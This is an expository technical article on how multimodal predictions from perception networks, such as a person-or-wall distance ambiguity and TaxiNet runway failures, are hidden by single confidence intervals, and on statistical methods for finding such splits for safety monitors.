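# Multimodal predictions from neural networks and the limits of single confidence intervals in safety monitoring

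## What a prediction with several peaks is, and what a safety monitor needs to know

A perception network is a neural network that uses sensor data, such as a camera image, to estimate things about the surroundings, such as what objects are there, where they are and how far away. Driverless cars and field robots use these estimates to steer and brake. Most scenes have one sensible answer, and the estimate is off by a little. But some scenes support two or more answers that are far apart. A pale shape ahead of a vehicle may be a person close by or a patch on a wall much farther away, and the image alone may not contain enough information to tell which.

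Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, describe the first death involving an assisted driving system, in May 2016, when the perception system mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky. They suggest that the system might have avoided the crash if it had assigned high uncertainty to its answer. That is plausible, but a system can express high uncertainty as a wide margin of error around a single answer or as a short list of answers, here trailer and sky, with a probability for each. The list is much more useful to a safety system, provided the probabilities are reliable.

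### Predictive distributions and modes

The short list is an informal version of a predictive distribution, which assigns probabilities to the possible values of the true quantity given the sensor input. For a distance in metres, this distribution is a curve, and the area under the curve between two distances is the probability that the true distance lies between them. A mode is a peak of the curve and represents one distinct answer that the scene supports. A multimodal prediction is a predictive distribution with two or more separated modes.

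Such a curve is usually written as a mixture, a weighted sum of simpler curves (components) whose weights add up to one. The number of peaks, or modes, can differ from the number of components. Two bell curves of equal weight and equal standard deviation merge into a single broad peak unless their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. The average heights of men and women are too close together to produce two peaks, although textbooks often use height as an example of a two-peaked distribution. Mild disagreement between two answers therefore produces one wide peak, and only well-separated answers create the problem that matters here.

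In robotics, "multimodal" also has an unrelated meaning: it describes systems with several types of sensor. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) uses "multiple sensor modalities" in this sense when it describes cross-checks between sensors, such as using a laser scanner to test whether a camera system has found the road correctly. The number of sensor types does not determine the number of peaks, and a single camera may produce a prediction with two. From here on, "multimodal" refers to predictions with several peaks.

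The predictive distribution is easy to confuse with the estimate distribution, which is the spread of a network's estimates for one known true state. Suppose an engineer parks a vehicle exactly 8 m from a person and takes a thousand pictures in sun, rain and dusk. The network's outputs over those pictures form the estimate distribution. It may also have two peaks, if the network's estimate jumps from 8 m to 20 m at dusk. But on the road there is only one picture and the true distance is unknown, so the vehicle needs the predictive distribution, which gives the probability of each true distance given that picture. Getting the predictive distribution from the estimate distribution also requires knowing how common each true state is.

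### A person or a wall

One made-up case will serve throughout. A camera-based estimator reports the distance to the nearest obstacle. In the frame at hand the obstacle is either a person at about 8 m, with weight 0.3, or a wall at about 20 m, with weight 0.7. Each answer has a standard deviation of 0.5 m. The vehicle needs 12 m to stop. Writing N(m, s) for a bell curve with centre m and standard deviation s, the predictive distribution of the distance d is

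p(d) = 0.3 × N(8, 0.5) + 0.7 × N(20, 0.5)

The weights are predicted frequencies. If someone measured the distances in many frames that look like this one, a person should turn out to be there in about 30 of every 100. Only one answer is true in any single frame. The two centres are 24 standard deviations apart, so the probability of an obstacle at 14 m, halfway between them, is practically zero.

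### Confidence, credible and prediction intervals

Engineers rarely pass a whole curve from one component to the next. They summarize it, most often as an interval, and the names for intervals cause a lot of confusion.

A confidence interval is for a fixed but unknown number, such as the average roll of a die, and it shrinks towards 3.5 as more rolls are observed. A prediction interval is for the next roll, and it stays at roughly 1 to 6 however many rolls anyone has seen. *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* (Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes, 2022) applies this distinction to neural networks. Its confidence interval should cover the true function value at a given input, meaning the average outcome for that input, while its prediction interval should cover the new outcome itself. If someone repeatedly drew fresh training data, trained a fresh network and built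 a fresh interval, a 95% interval of either kind would contain its target in 95% of those attempts. With enough data, a confidence interval for the person-or-wall frame would close in on the average distance over all such frames, where neither the person nor the wall ever stands.

In Bayesian statistics, an unknown number has a probability distribution based on prior assumptions and data. A 95% credible interval is a range that contains 95% of that probability. The unknown number can be a parameter or an outcome, and for an outcome the interval serves as a prediction interval.

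True confidence intervals are useful in perception safety. In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) analyse an automatic braking system that relies on an object detector. The probability that the detector picks up an obstacle in a given situation is fixed but unknown. They estimate it from labelled data, put a confidence interval around the estimate, and use the whole range of values to calculate how likely the car is to stay safe. The interval describes how the detector behaves in the long run, not where the obstacle is in the current frame.

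A "confidence interval" around a measured distance is usually a prediction interval. Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, use both "confidence interval" and "credible interval" for a range that should contain the outcome itself 90% of the time. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) introduces conformal prediction, which sizes such ranges from errors on held-out data, as a method for building confidence intervals, then calls the same ranges prediction intervals a few lines later. The mix-up is harmless as long as the reader checks whether the range should contain the next true value or some average.

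Whatever it is called, a range should be judged by its coverage, the share of cases in which the true value falls inside it. Actual coverage can be far from stated coverage. Kuleshov and colleagues show a forecast from a Bayesian neural network whose 90% interval misses most of the data points. Coverage is also an average over many cases, so if one frame in a hundred is ambiguous, an interval can reach 90% coverage overall while missing the true value in every ambiguous frame.

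In object detection, "confidence" has yet another meaning. *UTrack* (2024), a paper on tracking multiple objects, describes the standard output as the position and size of a box around each object, plus a score between 0 and 1 that correlates with the probability that the object belongs to its assigned class. Even a well-calibrated score applies only to the class, so a score of 0.9 for "person" doesn't indicate whether the person is 8 m or 11 m away. In deployment, users also have to choose a fixed cut-off, such as 0.5, and the output excludes every detection that scores below it, as *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) explains. An object that the detector misses never gets a score, which *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) treats as one of the main differences between evaluating detectors and evaluating classifiers.

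### Ambiguity in the scene and ignorance in the network

Two peaks can come from the scene or from the network. If the image does not contain the information that separates a person from a wall, even a perfect network with unlimited training data would have to output "0.3 and 0.7". Alternatively, the image may contain plenty of clues that the network never learned to use, perhaps because its training data had no people in pale coats. *Bayesian Deep Neural Networks for Supervised Learning of Single-View Depth* (2021), which covers judging distances from a single picture, distinguishes between what is missing from the input data and what the model has not learned.

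Uncertainty that comes from the scene is called aleatoric, and uncertainty that comes from the network is called epistemic. Kendall and Gal, who brought these terms into wide use in computer vision, define aleatoric uncertainty as noise inherent in the observations and epistemic uncertainty as ignorance about the model, which enough data would remove. When they mapped both over street scenes, aleatoric uncertainty rose at the edges of objects and for objects far from the camera, while epistemic uncertainty rose in visually difficult regions, including a footpath that the network failed to recognise. They also warn that aleatoric uncertainty alone cannot identify inputs unlike the training data. This is a problem for a safety monitor, which most needs to detect those inputs.

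When the peaks come from an ambiguous scene, a single network can produce both, but only if its output format can represent them. Kendall and Gal's depth network outputs one mean and one variance per pixel, so in a single pass it can flag a pixel as uncertain but cannot output two candidate depths.

With an ignorant network, the peaks appear when engineers compare several networks. A deep ensemble is a group of networks with the same design and the same training data, which differ in their random starting values and in the order in which they see the data. Each member outputs its own bell curve, and the ensemble's predictive distribution is the average of those curves:

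p(d) = (1/M) × [p₁(d) + p₂(d) + … + p_M(d)]

where M is the number of members. Suppose that ten networks look at a frame, that three of them answer 8 m and seven answer 20 m, and that each attaches a standard deviation of 0.5 m. Their average is exactly the person-or-wall curve above, although no individual network found the scene ambiguous. In practice the two peaks often do not survive the next step. Sluijterman and colleagues describe how the standard recipe treats the ensemble as a mixture and then reduces it to a single mean, a single variance and one interval. *Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision* (2019) likewise replaces the mixture with one bell curve. The information about two answers exists for a moment inside the calculation and is gone before anything downstream can use it.

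The distinction between uncertainty from the scene and uncertainty from the network is less firm than the two names suggest. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) calls it "a modeling decision about where to stop refining". A vehicle with one camera may have no way to settle the person-or-wall question, but one that also has a laser scanner can settle it by measurement. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) also finds that machine-learning work, including Kendall and Gal's, has given each term several incompatible meanings.

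*Position* (2025), a critical review of these definitions, gives an example that applies directly to scenes with two answers. Suppose learning has narrowed the candidates to two models, each certain of a different answer. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement between the candidates, but close to zero if it depends on how many candidates remain, because only two do. A monitor that sounds an alarm at "high epistemic uncertainty" could therefore stop the vehicle or let it drive on in front of the same pale shape, depending on which formula its builder picked.

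The source of the peaks matters less than their positions and weights for the decision to brake, but it matters more for deciding what to do afterwards. More training data can correct a network's ignorance but won't resolve an ambiguous image, which calls for another sensor or a closer look. The source also affects how far to trust the weights. A weight of 0.3 that a network learned from many similar frames is an estimate, possibly a poor one, of how often a person is present. Three votes out of ten in an ensemble only show how ten training runs turned out, and a person may not be present in 30% of such cases.

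### The question a runtime monitor has to answer

A runtime monitor checks a system while it operates and raises an alarm or triggers a safer action. Rahman and colleagues explain that robots need one because networks lose accuracy on data unlike their training data, and on the road there are no correct labels to compare the output with. The monitor can hand control to a simpler but safer system or a human operator, or put the robot into a fail-safe mode. Some of the monitors in their survey learn from examples of past failures, and others look for contradictions between successive frames, sensors or models. A further group relies on the uncertainty or confidence that comes with the perception output, and multimodal predictions cause trouble for these monitors.

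A single uncertainty number can be of some use to such a monitor. Rahman and colleagues cite simulator experiments by Michelmore and colleagues in which one measure of epistemic uncertainty was a promising sign that a self-driving car was about to crash. But Rahman and colleagues also report that networks often make errors with high confidence on unfamiliar data, so a low uncertainty number is only weak evidence of safety. The monitor in the running example also needs to know how probable it is that the distance is under 12 m, which it cannot work out from a general warning sign.

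The predictive distribution answers it directly. The probability is the area under the curve to the left of 12 m. That point lies eight standard deviations above the person's centre and sixteen below the wall's, so practically all of the person's weight falls on the dangerous side and practically none of the wall's:

P(d < 12) ≈ 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3

The risk depends on which peak is the true one, and the half-metre spread within each peak adds a negligible amount. The peak at 8 m is a hazard mode, meaning a mode under which the planned action would break the safety requirement. Whether a peak is a hazard mode depends on the plan. For a slower vehicle that needs 7 m to stop, the same two peaks give a probability of only about 0.007 that there is too little room. At the higher speed, an estimator that outputs only its most likely answer would report 20 m, which is 8 m more than the stopping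 distance. That output would give the monitor no indication of the three-in-ten chance that a person is standing within the stopping distance.

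## How to find the scenes in which predictions split

Ambiguous frames usually make up a small share of a validation set, and the labels don't identify them, since a label gives the true distance but not whether the image contained enough information to work it out. To find these frames, a builder needs to know what makes a scene ambiguous and then search the network's errors for signs of it.

### How one scene comes to support several answers

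A pixel on the edge of an object is the simplest case. Each pixel collects light from a small patch of the scene, and at the edge of a parked car that patch is part car and part background. A depth network, which estimates the distance to the surface in each pixel, has to assign the pixel to one or the other. If the car is 8 m away and the wall behind it is 20 m away, either distance is a reasonable answer, but their average, 14 m, is not the distance to anything in the scene.

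In *Inferring Distributions Over Depth from a Single Image*, Yang, Hu and Ramanan (2019) built a network for pixels whose depth is ambiguous. One of their examples is a row of pixels across a street scene that could belong to a car in front, a car behind it or a building at the back. Another is a glass table, where the tabletop and the wall seen through it both fit the image. They divided the depth range into 64 intervals, narrow near the camera and wider farther away, and trained a separate yes-or-no classifier for each. Each pixel gets 64 scores, which can have several peaks across the depth range. For comparison, they trained a network with the same backbone that outputs one bell curve per pixel.

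On KITTI, a standard set of street scenes, the 64-interval network had an average relative error of 8.9%, compared with 10.3% for the bell-curve network. It was also slightly better at ranking pixels from most to least reliable, although part of this is probably due to its better depth estimates. When Yang and colleagues built a 3D map from the output and left out the least certain fifth of the pixels, the share of correct map cells rose from 88.3% to 89.9% and memory use fell by a quarter. The omitted pixels had caused streaks, which tend to appear in the map at edges and on reflective surfaces.

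There is less evidence that the peaks themselves are right. It consists of example images and a test in which the network could give several depths per pixel and only the best one counted. The error kept falling as more answers were allowed, but these answers were the highest-scoring intervals, so several of them may have been neighbours within one peak. The single depth that the network reports is the average over all 64 intervals. On KITTI, that average had a lower relative error than the most likely interval (8.9% against 9.2%), even though at an edge it can fall in the empty space between two surfaces. A network can therefore have a low overall error and still report impossible depths at edges.

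Symmetric objects cause a similar problem with orientation. Seen from the side, a couch facing left differs only in small details from one facing right. In *Probabilistic Category-Level Pose Estimation via Segmentation and Predicted-Shape Priors*, Burchfiel and Konidaris (2019) found that a network that gave a single answer got the orientation wrong by more than 15 degrees for 6.87% of views of cars, 13.57% of planes and 31.27% of couches. A version that could output several orientations and then checked candidates against the object's outline reduced the figure for couches to 5.95%. Without the outline check it was about 9%, so most of the improvement came with the change to several answers. Burchfiel and Konidaris hypothesize that couches did so badly because of their symmetry.

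A detector's cut-off can make the reported distance jump even when the image barely changes. Suppose the cut-off is 0.5, and the person at 8 m scores 0.52 in one frame and 0.48 in the next. The system first reports an obstacle at 8 m, then drops the person and reports the wall at 20 m as the nearest obstacle. Laser scanners can also miss objects. Yang and colleagues show a truck whose black paint reflected so little light that the scanner recorded nothing over much of its body. A system that relied on the scanner alone would have treated that area as free road, but their camera network marked it as highly uncertain.

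When a parked van occludes the pavement behind it, the image is the same whether someone is about to step out or nobody is there, and the detector reports no person either way. Finding both outcomes requires collecting many such frames and checking what was behind the van in each.

At a junction, the uncertainty is about where a car will go next. In two seconds, a car approaching at 10 m/s will be either 20 m further along the same road or partway into a side street. A better camera can't show a turn that the driver hasn't started, although an indicator light or the car's position in its lane can change the probabilities. Recorded drives provide labels for these scenes without manual labelling, since the log includes where each car went.

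### Runway markings and the centreline

Several research groups have studied TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway or taxiway. A camera on the right wing takes pictures, and for each one a network gives a single estimate of the aircraft's distance from the centreline and a single estimate of the angle at which it is pointing. A simple controller then steers towards the line.

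Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, ran TaxiNet in a flight simulator from the same starting position and heading at different times of day. In the morning, the network mistook a marking on the runway's side strip for the centreline, and the aircraft followed it off the runway. At night, the marking was too dark to see, and the aircraft taxied correctly. From a starting point further along, where the centreline was visible in the morning but not at night, the aircraft taxied correctly in the morning and left the runway at night.

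The morning image contained two painted lines, but the network could output a position relative to only one. Chakraborty and colleagues plot the aircraft's paths and the unsafe starting positions but not histograms of the estimates, so we can only infer a second peak from where the aircraft went. This inference is fairly safe because the aircraft would steer towards the side marking only if the network had estimated its position from the wrong line.

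Other TaxiNet failures come from missing information. In *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty and Bansal (2022) mapped the network's error over many combinations of position and heading. The error was largest when the aircraft was close to the runway's edge and pointing away from the centre, so little of the runway was in view. A map like this shows where to look for split predictions, but a large average error may come from one wide peak or two narrow ones.

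### One image, or many images of one true state

TaxiNet's morning and night estimates come from the distribution of estimates for one true state, but an onboard monitor needs the predictive distribution for the one image it has.

A table of counts makes the difference concrete. Suppose an engineer collects 100 frames with a person at 8 m and 100 frames with a wall at 20 m, and records what a single-output estimator reports:

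| True state | Output near 8 m | Output near 20 m |
|---|---|---|
| Person at 8 m | 60 | 40 |
| Wall at 20 m | 0 | 100 |

Each row is an estimate distribution. The person's row has two peaks, with weights 0.6 and 0.4, and the wall's row has one. The monitor needs the probability of a person given the output, which comes from the columns. Of the 140 frames with an output near 20 m, 40 contain a person, so the probability is 40/140, or about 0.29. Every frame with an output near 8 m contains a person.

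Only the columns depend on how often each true state occurs. If one frame in ten contains a person, then in 1,000 frames, 40 of the 100 with a person produce an output near 20 m, as do the 900 with only the wall. The probability of a person given that output falls to 40/940, or about 0.04, although the estimator hasn't changed. The columns also use only the estimator's output, which may leave out clues in the image, so a better network could have a sharper predictive distribution for the same frame.

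Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, measured the rows for TaxiNet. They define

α(s, s′) = the probability that the network reports state s′ for a random image taken in true state s

and estimate it by counting outputs over 11,108 labelled images. The counts are valid only if the images represent the conditions the aircraft will meet and those conditions stay the same. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) uses the same kind of map from true states to outputs. These error models become useful again when a monitor combines several frames.

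*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) works in the other direction, from an output back to the true states that could have produced it. It uses a second network to turn a perceived distance into a set of possible true distances. On test scenarios outside the training data, the set contained the true distance in 91.2% of cases.

A monitor that reads only the estimator's output cannot detect the second mode, because it receives "20 m" both in the 40 frames with a person and in the 100 frames with a wall. Finding the split requires many frames and their labels. Running several networks gives only limited help. Chakraborty and colleagues trained five versions of TaxiNet and treated a large disagreement between them as a sign of failure. In some states all five agreed on a wrong answer, and in others they disagreed although the aircraft taxied safely.

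### Grouping and plotting the errors

The search therefore has to be done offline, on labelled data. The first step is to group the validation frames by kind of scene, using whatever the log contains, such as location, time of day, weather, and the true position of the vehicle and nearby objects. The frames need to be grouped in two ways. Grouping frames with the same true state shows whether the estimates split, as in the runway case. Grouping frames that look alike, or that produced the same output, shows whether the true values split, and only this second grouping can reveal the person behind the van.

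Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) give a good worked example of grouping in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*. They simulated more than 4,000 runs of TaxiNet with random starting positions, times of day and weather. The aircraft had to get within 1.5 m of the centreline in ten seconds and stay there, and it did so in 55.2% of runs. That overall figure did not explain why runs failed, so they plotted the result of each run against one condition at a time.

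The plot against distance along the runway showed good and bad runs mixed almost everywhere except between about 1,350 and 1,500 m, where the aircraft veered completely off. Another runway crosses there and hides both the centreline and the edge markings. The plot against time of day showed erratic results on clear afternoons. Fremont and colleagues noticed that the aircraft's shadow entered the picture shortly after noon, so they repeated the runs with shadows switched off in the simulator, and the erratic results disappeared. They also repeated the failed runs with the true values in place of the network's estimates, and all of them succeeded, which ruled out the steering controller as the cause.

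The plots for each group show how well the aircraft followed the line. Finding modes requires histograms of the raw estimates or errors for the same groups, because the controller could also produce two peaks in the steering result. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) also divides the possible states into regions, and it sets error bounds that depend on the state because the size of the error varies between regions. But two regions with the same bound can have error distributions with quite different shapes.

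Some histograms show two peaks only because of how the axis is laid out. Angles are a common cause, because orientations of 179 and −179 degrees are two degrees apart but land at opposite ends of the axis. Class labels can also cause it when their numbers don't follow the physical order. The TaxiNet data of Păsăreanu and colleagues use 0 for a straight heading, 1 for negative and 2 for positive. For aircraft with a positive heading, the output shares for classes 0, 1 and 2 are 0.377, 0.107 and 0.516, which looks like two peaks. In the physical order of negative, straight and positive, the shares are 0.107, 0.377 and 0.516, which form a single peak.

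Chakraborty and colleagues found states in which the network's error was large but the aircraft recovered, and others in which a small error grew until the aircraft left the runway. So a builder with limited time should begin with the groups of scenes in which a second prediction would change whether the planned action is safe.

### Testing a group for two peaks

Looking at the histograms may be enough for a few dozen groups, but with hundreds, a statistical test helps pick out the ones worth looking at. The usual choice is the dip test, published by Hartigan and Hartigan in 1985.

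1. Sort the values in the group and draw the curve that shows, for each value x, the share of frames at or below x. For a distribution with one peak, the ideal curve gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it. With two separated peaks, it is steep, then nearly level, then steep again.
2. Find the single-peaked curve that fits best, and measure the largest vertical gap between it and the data. This gap is the dip. In symbols, Dip = min over G of max over x of |F(x) − G(x)|, where F is the curve from the data and G ranges over all single-peaked curves.
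3. Draw many random samples of the same size from a uniform distribution, which is flat and so only just counts as single-peaked, and compute their dips. If the group's dip is larger than, say, 95% of them, reject the idea of one peak.

The comparison has to use the same sample size because random dips shrink as samples grow. Di Martino, Cinelli and Cerqueti (2025), in *Z-Dip*, replace the separate thresholds with one score:

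Z = (Dip − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the dip in uniform samples of that size, taken from a table of simulations. One threshold on Z then works for groups of any size. The score is less suitable for ranking groups by how clearly they split. For data with two peaks it grows with the square root of the sample size, as Di Martino and colleagues show themselves, so a group of 4,000 frames scores about twice as high as a group of 1,000 with the same shape. They also report that the dip test reacts to trivial irregularities in very large samples, and they correct for this by testing a smaller random part of the data.

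The test's weakness with rare peaks is more serious for safety work. The dip of a two-peaked distribution can't exceed the weight of the smaller peak, because moving that share of the frames into the larger peak would leave only one. If the estimator misses a person in 2 of 100 frames, the dip from that split is at most 0.02, well within the random variation for a sample of that size. A group that passes the test may therefore still contain a rare hazard mode, so the images behind any small cluster of large errors are worth checking whatever the test result.

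Testing many groups can produce false alarms. At the 5% level, 200 groups with one peak each could produce up to about ten. *Feature Selection For High-Dimensional Clustering* (2014), which runs the dip test on many variables at once, uses a much stricter level for each test to keep the chance of even one false alarm small. The simplest way to do this is to divide 5% by the number of groups, but that makes rare peaks even harder to detect. When the test only decides which images a person will look at, a few false alarms are probably better than missing rare peaks.

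Silverman's test, an alternative to the dip test, can also estimate the number of peaks. It smooths the histogram until only a chosen number of peaks is left. If this takes heavy smoothing, there is evidence of more peaks than that. According to *Macros to Conduct Tests of Multimodality in SAS* (2018), Silverman's test detects real peaks more reliably than the dip test in moderate and large samples, but the original version may also find false ones in the tails. Both tests handle one variable at a time. For outputs with several variables, such as a full position and orientation, *A Multivariate Unimodality Test Harnessing the Dip Statistic of Mahalanobis Distances* (2023) uses random projections to reduce the data to one-dimensional distances, then applies the dip test to them.

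### Comparing one component with two

A test for several peaks doesn't give their positions or weights, but fitting a mixture of two bell curves to half of the frames in the group estimates both. To check whether the mixture fits better than a single bell curve, you can fit a single curve to the same half and compare how much probability density each gives to the other half. The comparison needs separate frames because two curves always match the data they were fitted to at least as well as one.

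Suppose the estimates in a group follow the same curve as the person-or-wall distances. The best single bell curve then has its centre at 16.4 m and a standard deviation of 5.5 m. *Mixture Dense Regression for Object Detection and Human Pose Estimation* (Varamesh and Tuytelaars, 2019) describes this effect, in which a single curve fitted to two-peaked data has its centre between the two peaks. The mixture gives the remaining frames a density about six times as high as the single curve does, on geometric average, so even a small group is enough to show that the predictions split.

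The mixture can also fit better when there is only one peak, since two curves often match a lopsided or long-tailed peak more closely than one. The two components may also correspond to different kinds of images, each with a single answer. In a detector that Varamesh and Tuytelaars trained with several components, the components divided objects mainly by size, and for human poses they separated front views from back views. Having separate components for large and small objects doesn't show that any single image was ambiguous.

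The fitted centres and spreads help to tell these cases apart. *Maximum Number of Modes of Gaussian Mixtures* (2017) states the rule behind the example of men's and women's heights: two equally weighted bell curves with the same standard deviation σ form two peaks only if their centres are more than 2σ apart. With unequal weights the centres have to be further apart, and *The topography of multivariate normal mixtures* gives the range of weights that produces two peaks at each distance above 2σ. At 2.5σ, the smaller component needs a weight of at least about 0.38 to form its own peak. At 3σ it needs about 0.19, and at 4σ a little over 0.01. A component with less weight than this still adds probability, but it appears as a shoulder on the side of the larger peak. A shoulder inside the stopping distance matters as much as a peak of the same weight.

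### How pooling hides the split

This works only if the groups are narrow enough. Suppose one frame in a hundred comes from the person-or-wall scene, and the estimate is 12 m too long in 40% of those frames. In a validation set of 10,000 frames, only 40 have this error. They raise the average error by about 5 cm and the dip statistic by at most 0.004. In a histogram of just the 100 frames from that scene, the same 40 errors form an obvious second peak.

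Pooling also spreads out the second peak, because the error is 12 m where the wall stands 12 m behind the person but 5 m or 30 m in other places. The pooled errors look like the long tail of one distribution, which many engineers would treat as ordinary noise with a few outliers. Pooling can also hide effects that cancel. In the TaxiNet runs of Fremont and colleagues, performance was much worse under dark cloud than under a clear sky at 8 am but better at 2 pm, so an average over the day would understate how much the weather matters.

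Coarse categories have a similar effect. Păsăreanu and colleagues sorted TaxiNet's position estimates into five classes covering 16 m. Each row of their counts has one peak when the classes are in physical order, but the classes average about 3 m wide, and each row combines all the lighting conditions and places in the data. The network reported a negative heading in 211 of the 1,972 images in which the aircraft's heading was positive. The three heading classes are too coarse to show whether those 211 are the far end of a wide spread or a separate cluster in which the network followed the wrong line, but the original, unsorted estimates would show this.

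Narrow groups also contain fewer frames, which makes rare peaks harder to detect, and they describe only the conditions in the data. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) criticise safety guarantees that assume a fixed error bound or one known error distribution. A list of ambiguous scenes from one site has the same limitation. Chakraborty and colleagues trained a failure detector on images from three runways and tested it on others. Yellow lines on one test runway misled TaxiNet, and the detector did poorly on those failures because none of the training runways had yellow lines.

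## Why one interval or one confidence score gives the wrong answer

A real network gets the positions and weights of the peaks somewhat wrong, so after a bad decision it can be hard to tell whether the network or the summary of its output caused it. Suppose that the network's predictive distribution for the person-or-wall frame is exactly right, with weight 0.3 on a person at about 8 m and weight 0.7 on a wall at about 20 m, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. Any remaining error then comes from the summary.

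### The mean and variance of two answers

For a mixture of two components with weights w₁ and w₂, centres m₁ and m₂, and standard deviations s₁ and s₂,

mean = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂

variance = w₁s₁² + w₂s₂² + w₁w₂(m₁ − m₂)²

The first two terms of the variance are the average spread within the peaks. The third comes from not knowing which peak is the true one, and it grows with the square of the distance between them. For the person and the wall,

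mean = 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 20 = 16.4 m

variance = 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.7 × 12² = 0.25 + 30.24 = 30.49 m²

so the standard deviation is about 5.5 m. The third term makes up 99% of the variance. A sharper camera that halved the spread of each peak would reduce the standard deviation by only about 2 cm.

The mean, 16.4 m, describes this frame poorly, yet it is what a network trained on squared error learns to output. The probability that the obstacle is within a metre of 16.4 m is about 7 in 100 million, while a bell curve with the same mean and variance would give 14%. Bishop (1994), in *Mixture Density Networks*, points out that a mean and a variance cannot distinguish a bell curve from any other distribution that shares them.

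### Three ways to state 95%

An engineer who wants a range that contains the true distance 95% of the time can calculate one in several ways. The most familiar is to take the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations, which is correct for a bell curve. Here that gives a range of 5.6 to 27.2 m.

The central (or equal-tailed) interval leaves 2.5% of the probability on each side. For this frame it runs from 7.3 to 20.9 m. *Scoring Interval Forecasts* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2020) distinguishes it from the shortest interval, the narrowest single range with the required probability. With two peaks this far apart the distinction hardly matters, because any single range that includes both must also include the space between them. The shortest interval is less than a centimetre shorter than the central one.

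A highest-density region can consist of several separate ranges. It contains every distance d at which the density p(d) is at least t, where t is the highest threshold at which the region still holds 95% of the probability. For the person and the wall, t is about 0.057 per metre, and the region has two ranges, from 7.15 to 8.85 m and from 18.93 to 21.07 m. Their total width is 3.8 m, compared with 13.6 m for the central interval and 21.6 m for the bell-curve interval.

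O'Neill (2022), in *Computing highest density regions for continuous univariate distributions with known probability functions*, proves that no region smaller than the highest-density region has the same probability. Any other region of the same total width includes distances with a density below t in place of an equal width of distances with a density of at least t, so it can't hold more probability.

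One way to compute the region is by sampling:

1. Draw a large number of distances from the predictive distribution, say 100,000, and compute the density at each.
2. Sort these densities and take as the threshold the value that 5% of them fall below.
3. Search the range of possible distances for all those with a density above the threshold.

The third step usually runs over a grid of distances, and O'Neill warns that a grid search can miss remote parts of a distribution. With steps of several metres, the search could miss the person's peak, so the steps should be much smaller than the width of the narrowest peak.

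Statisticians have long recommended highest-density regions. *Highest-density forecast regions for nonlinear and non-normal time series models* proposes them for forecasts with several peaks, where an interval symmetric about the mean may be unsuitable. *Towards Instance-Wise Calibration* (2022) describes them as considerably smaller than intervals when a distribution has several peaks or a long tail on one side. In the examples plotted in *Nonparametric Modal Regression* (Chen, Genovese and colleagues, 2016), the ordinary regression curve misses the main trends in data with several branches, and its 95% bands are much wider than bands drawn around each branch. *Breiman's "Two Cultures" Revisited and Reconciled* (2020) gives an example from real data, a prediction for the 1982 Dodge Rampage. The bell-curve interval was almost three times as wide as the highest-density region, which split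 into a separate piece for each peak.

The highest-density region looks like the best of the three ranges because it is the smallest, leaves out distances that practically cannot occur, and shows that there are two answers. At these weights it also leads to the right decision. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) describes a conservative rule that permits an action only if the action satisfies the safety constraints in every state within the uncertainty set. Under this rule, a vehicle that needs 12 m to stop must brake unless the nearest distance in the range is at least 12 m. All three ranges start well below that, so the vehicle brakes whichever one the monitor uses.

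### A person with a weight of 0.03

If the same two answers are possible but the person is ten times less likely, with a weight of 0.03, the mean moves to 19.6 m and the standard deviation falls to 2.1 m. The table shows the three 95% ranges at weights of 0.3, 0.03 and 0.02.

| Weight of the person | Mean ± 1.96 standard deviations | Central interval | Highest-density region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5.6 to 27.2 m | 7.3 to 20.9 m | 7.2 to 8.8 m and 18.9 to 21.1 m |
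| 0.03 | 15.5 to 23.8 m | 8.5 to 21.0 m | 18.8 to 21.2 m |
| 0.02 | 16.3 to 23.2 m | 18.7 to 21.0 m | 18.9 to 21.1 m |

When the chance of an obstacle within 12 m is 0.03, the bell-curve interval and the highest-density region both start beyond 12 m, so a monitor that applies Or's rule to either of them lets the vehicle drive on. A monitor that works with probabilities does no better if it assumes a bell curve, because the curve with this mean and variance gives a chance of about 0.00014, and the true chance is about 200 times as high.

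Only the central interval still reaches into the stopping distance, but its lower end, at 8.5 m, excludes the nearest five-sixths of the person's peak. If a person is there, the true distance is probably shorter than any in the interval. At a weight of 0.02, the person's whole peak falls within the 2.5% of probability below the central interval, and the lower end jumps to 18.7 m. A small change in the weight, well within the error of a real network, therefore moves the lower end by about 10 m.

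Each summary stops triggering a warning at a different value of the weight assigned to the person. The bell-curve interval lies entirely beyond the 12 m limit once that weight is below about 0.093. At a weight of 0.09, it runs from 12.1 to 25.7 m and contains the true distance in only 91% of cases. The shortest single interval excludes the person once the weight is below 0.05, the highest-density region does so at just under 0.04, and the central interval at 0.025. These thresholds depend on the 95% level and the shape of the distribution, not on how bad it would be to hit someone.

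None of this violates the 95% coverage guarantee, except with the bell-curve interval. At a weight of 0.03, the highest-density region contains the true distance in exactly 95% of cases, but the other 5% include every case with a person. This can happen because coverage limits how much probability a region may leave out, not which values. The highest-density region stays small by leaving out the least dense values first, so it drops a rare hazard mode before anything else important. Allowing a prediction set to have several pieces therefore does not by itself make it safe.

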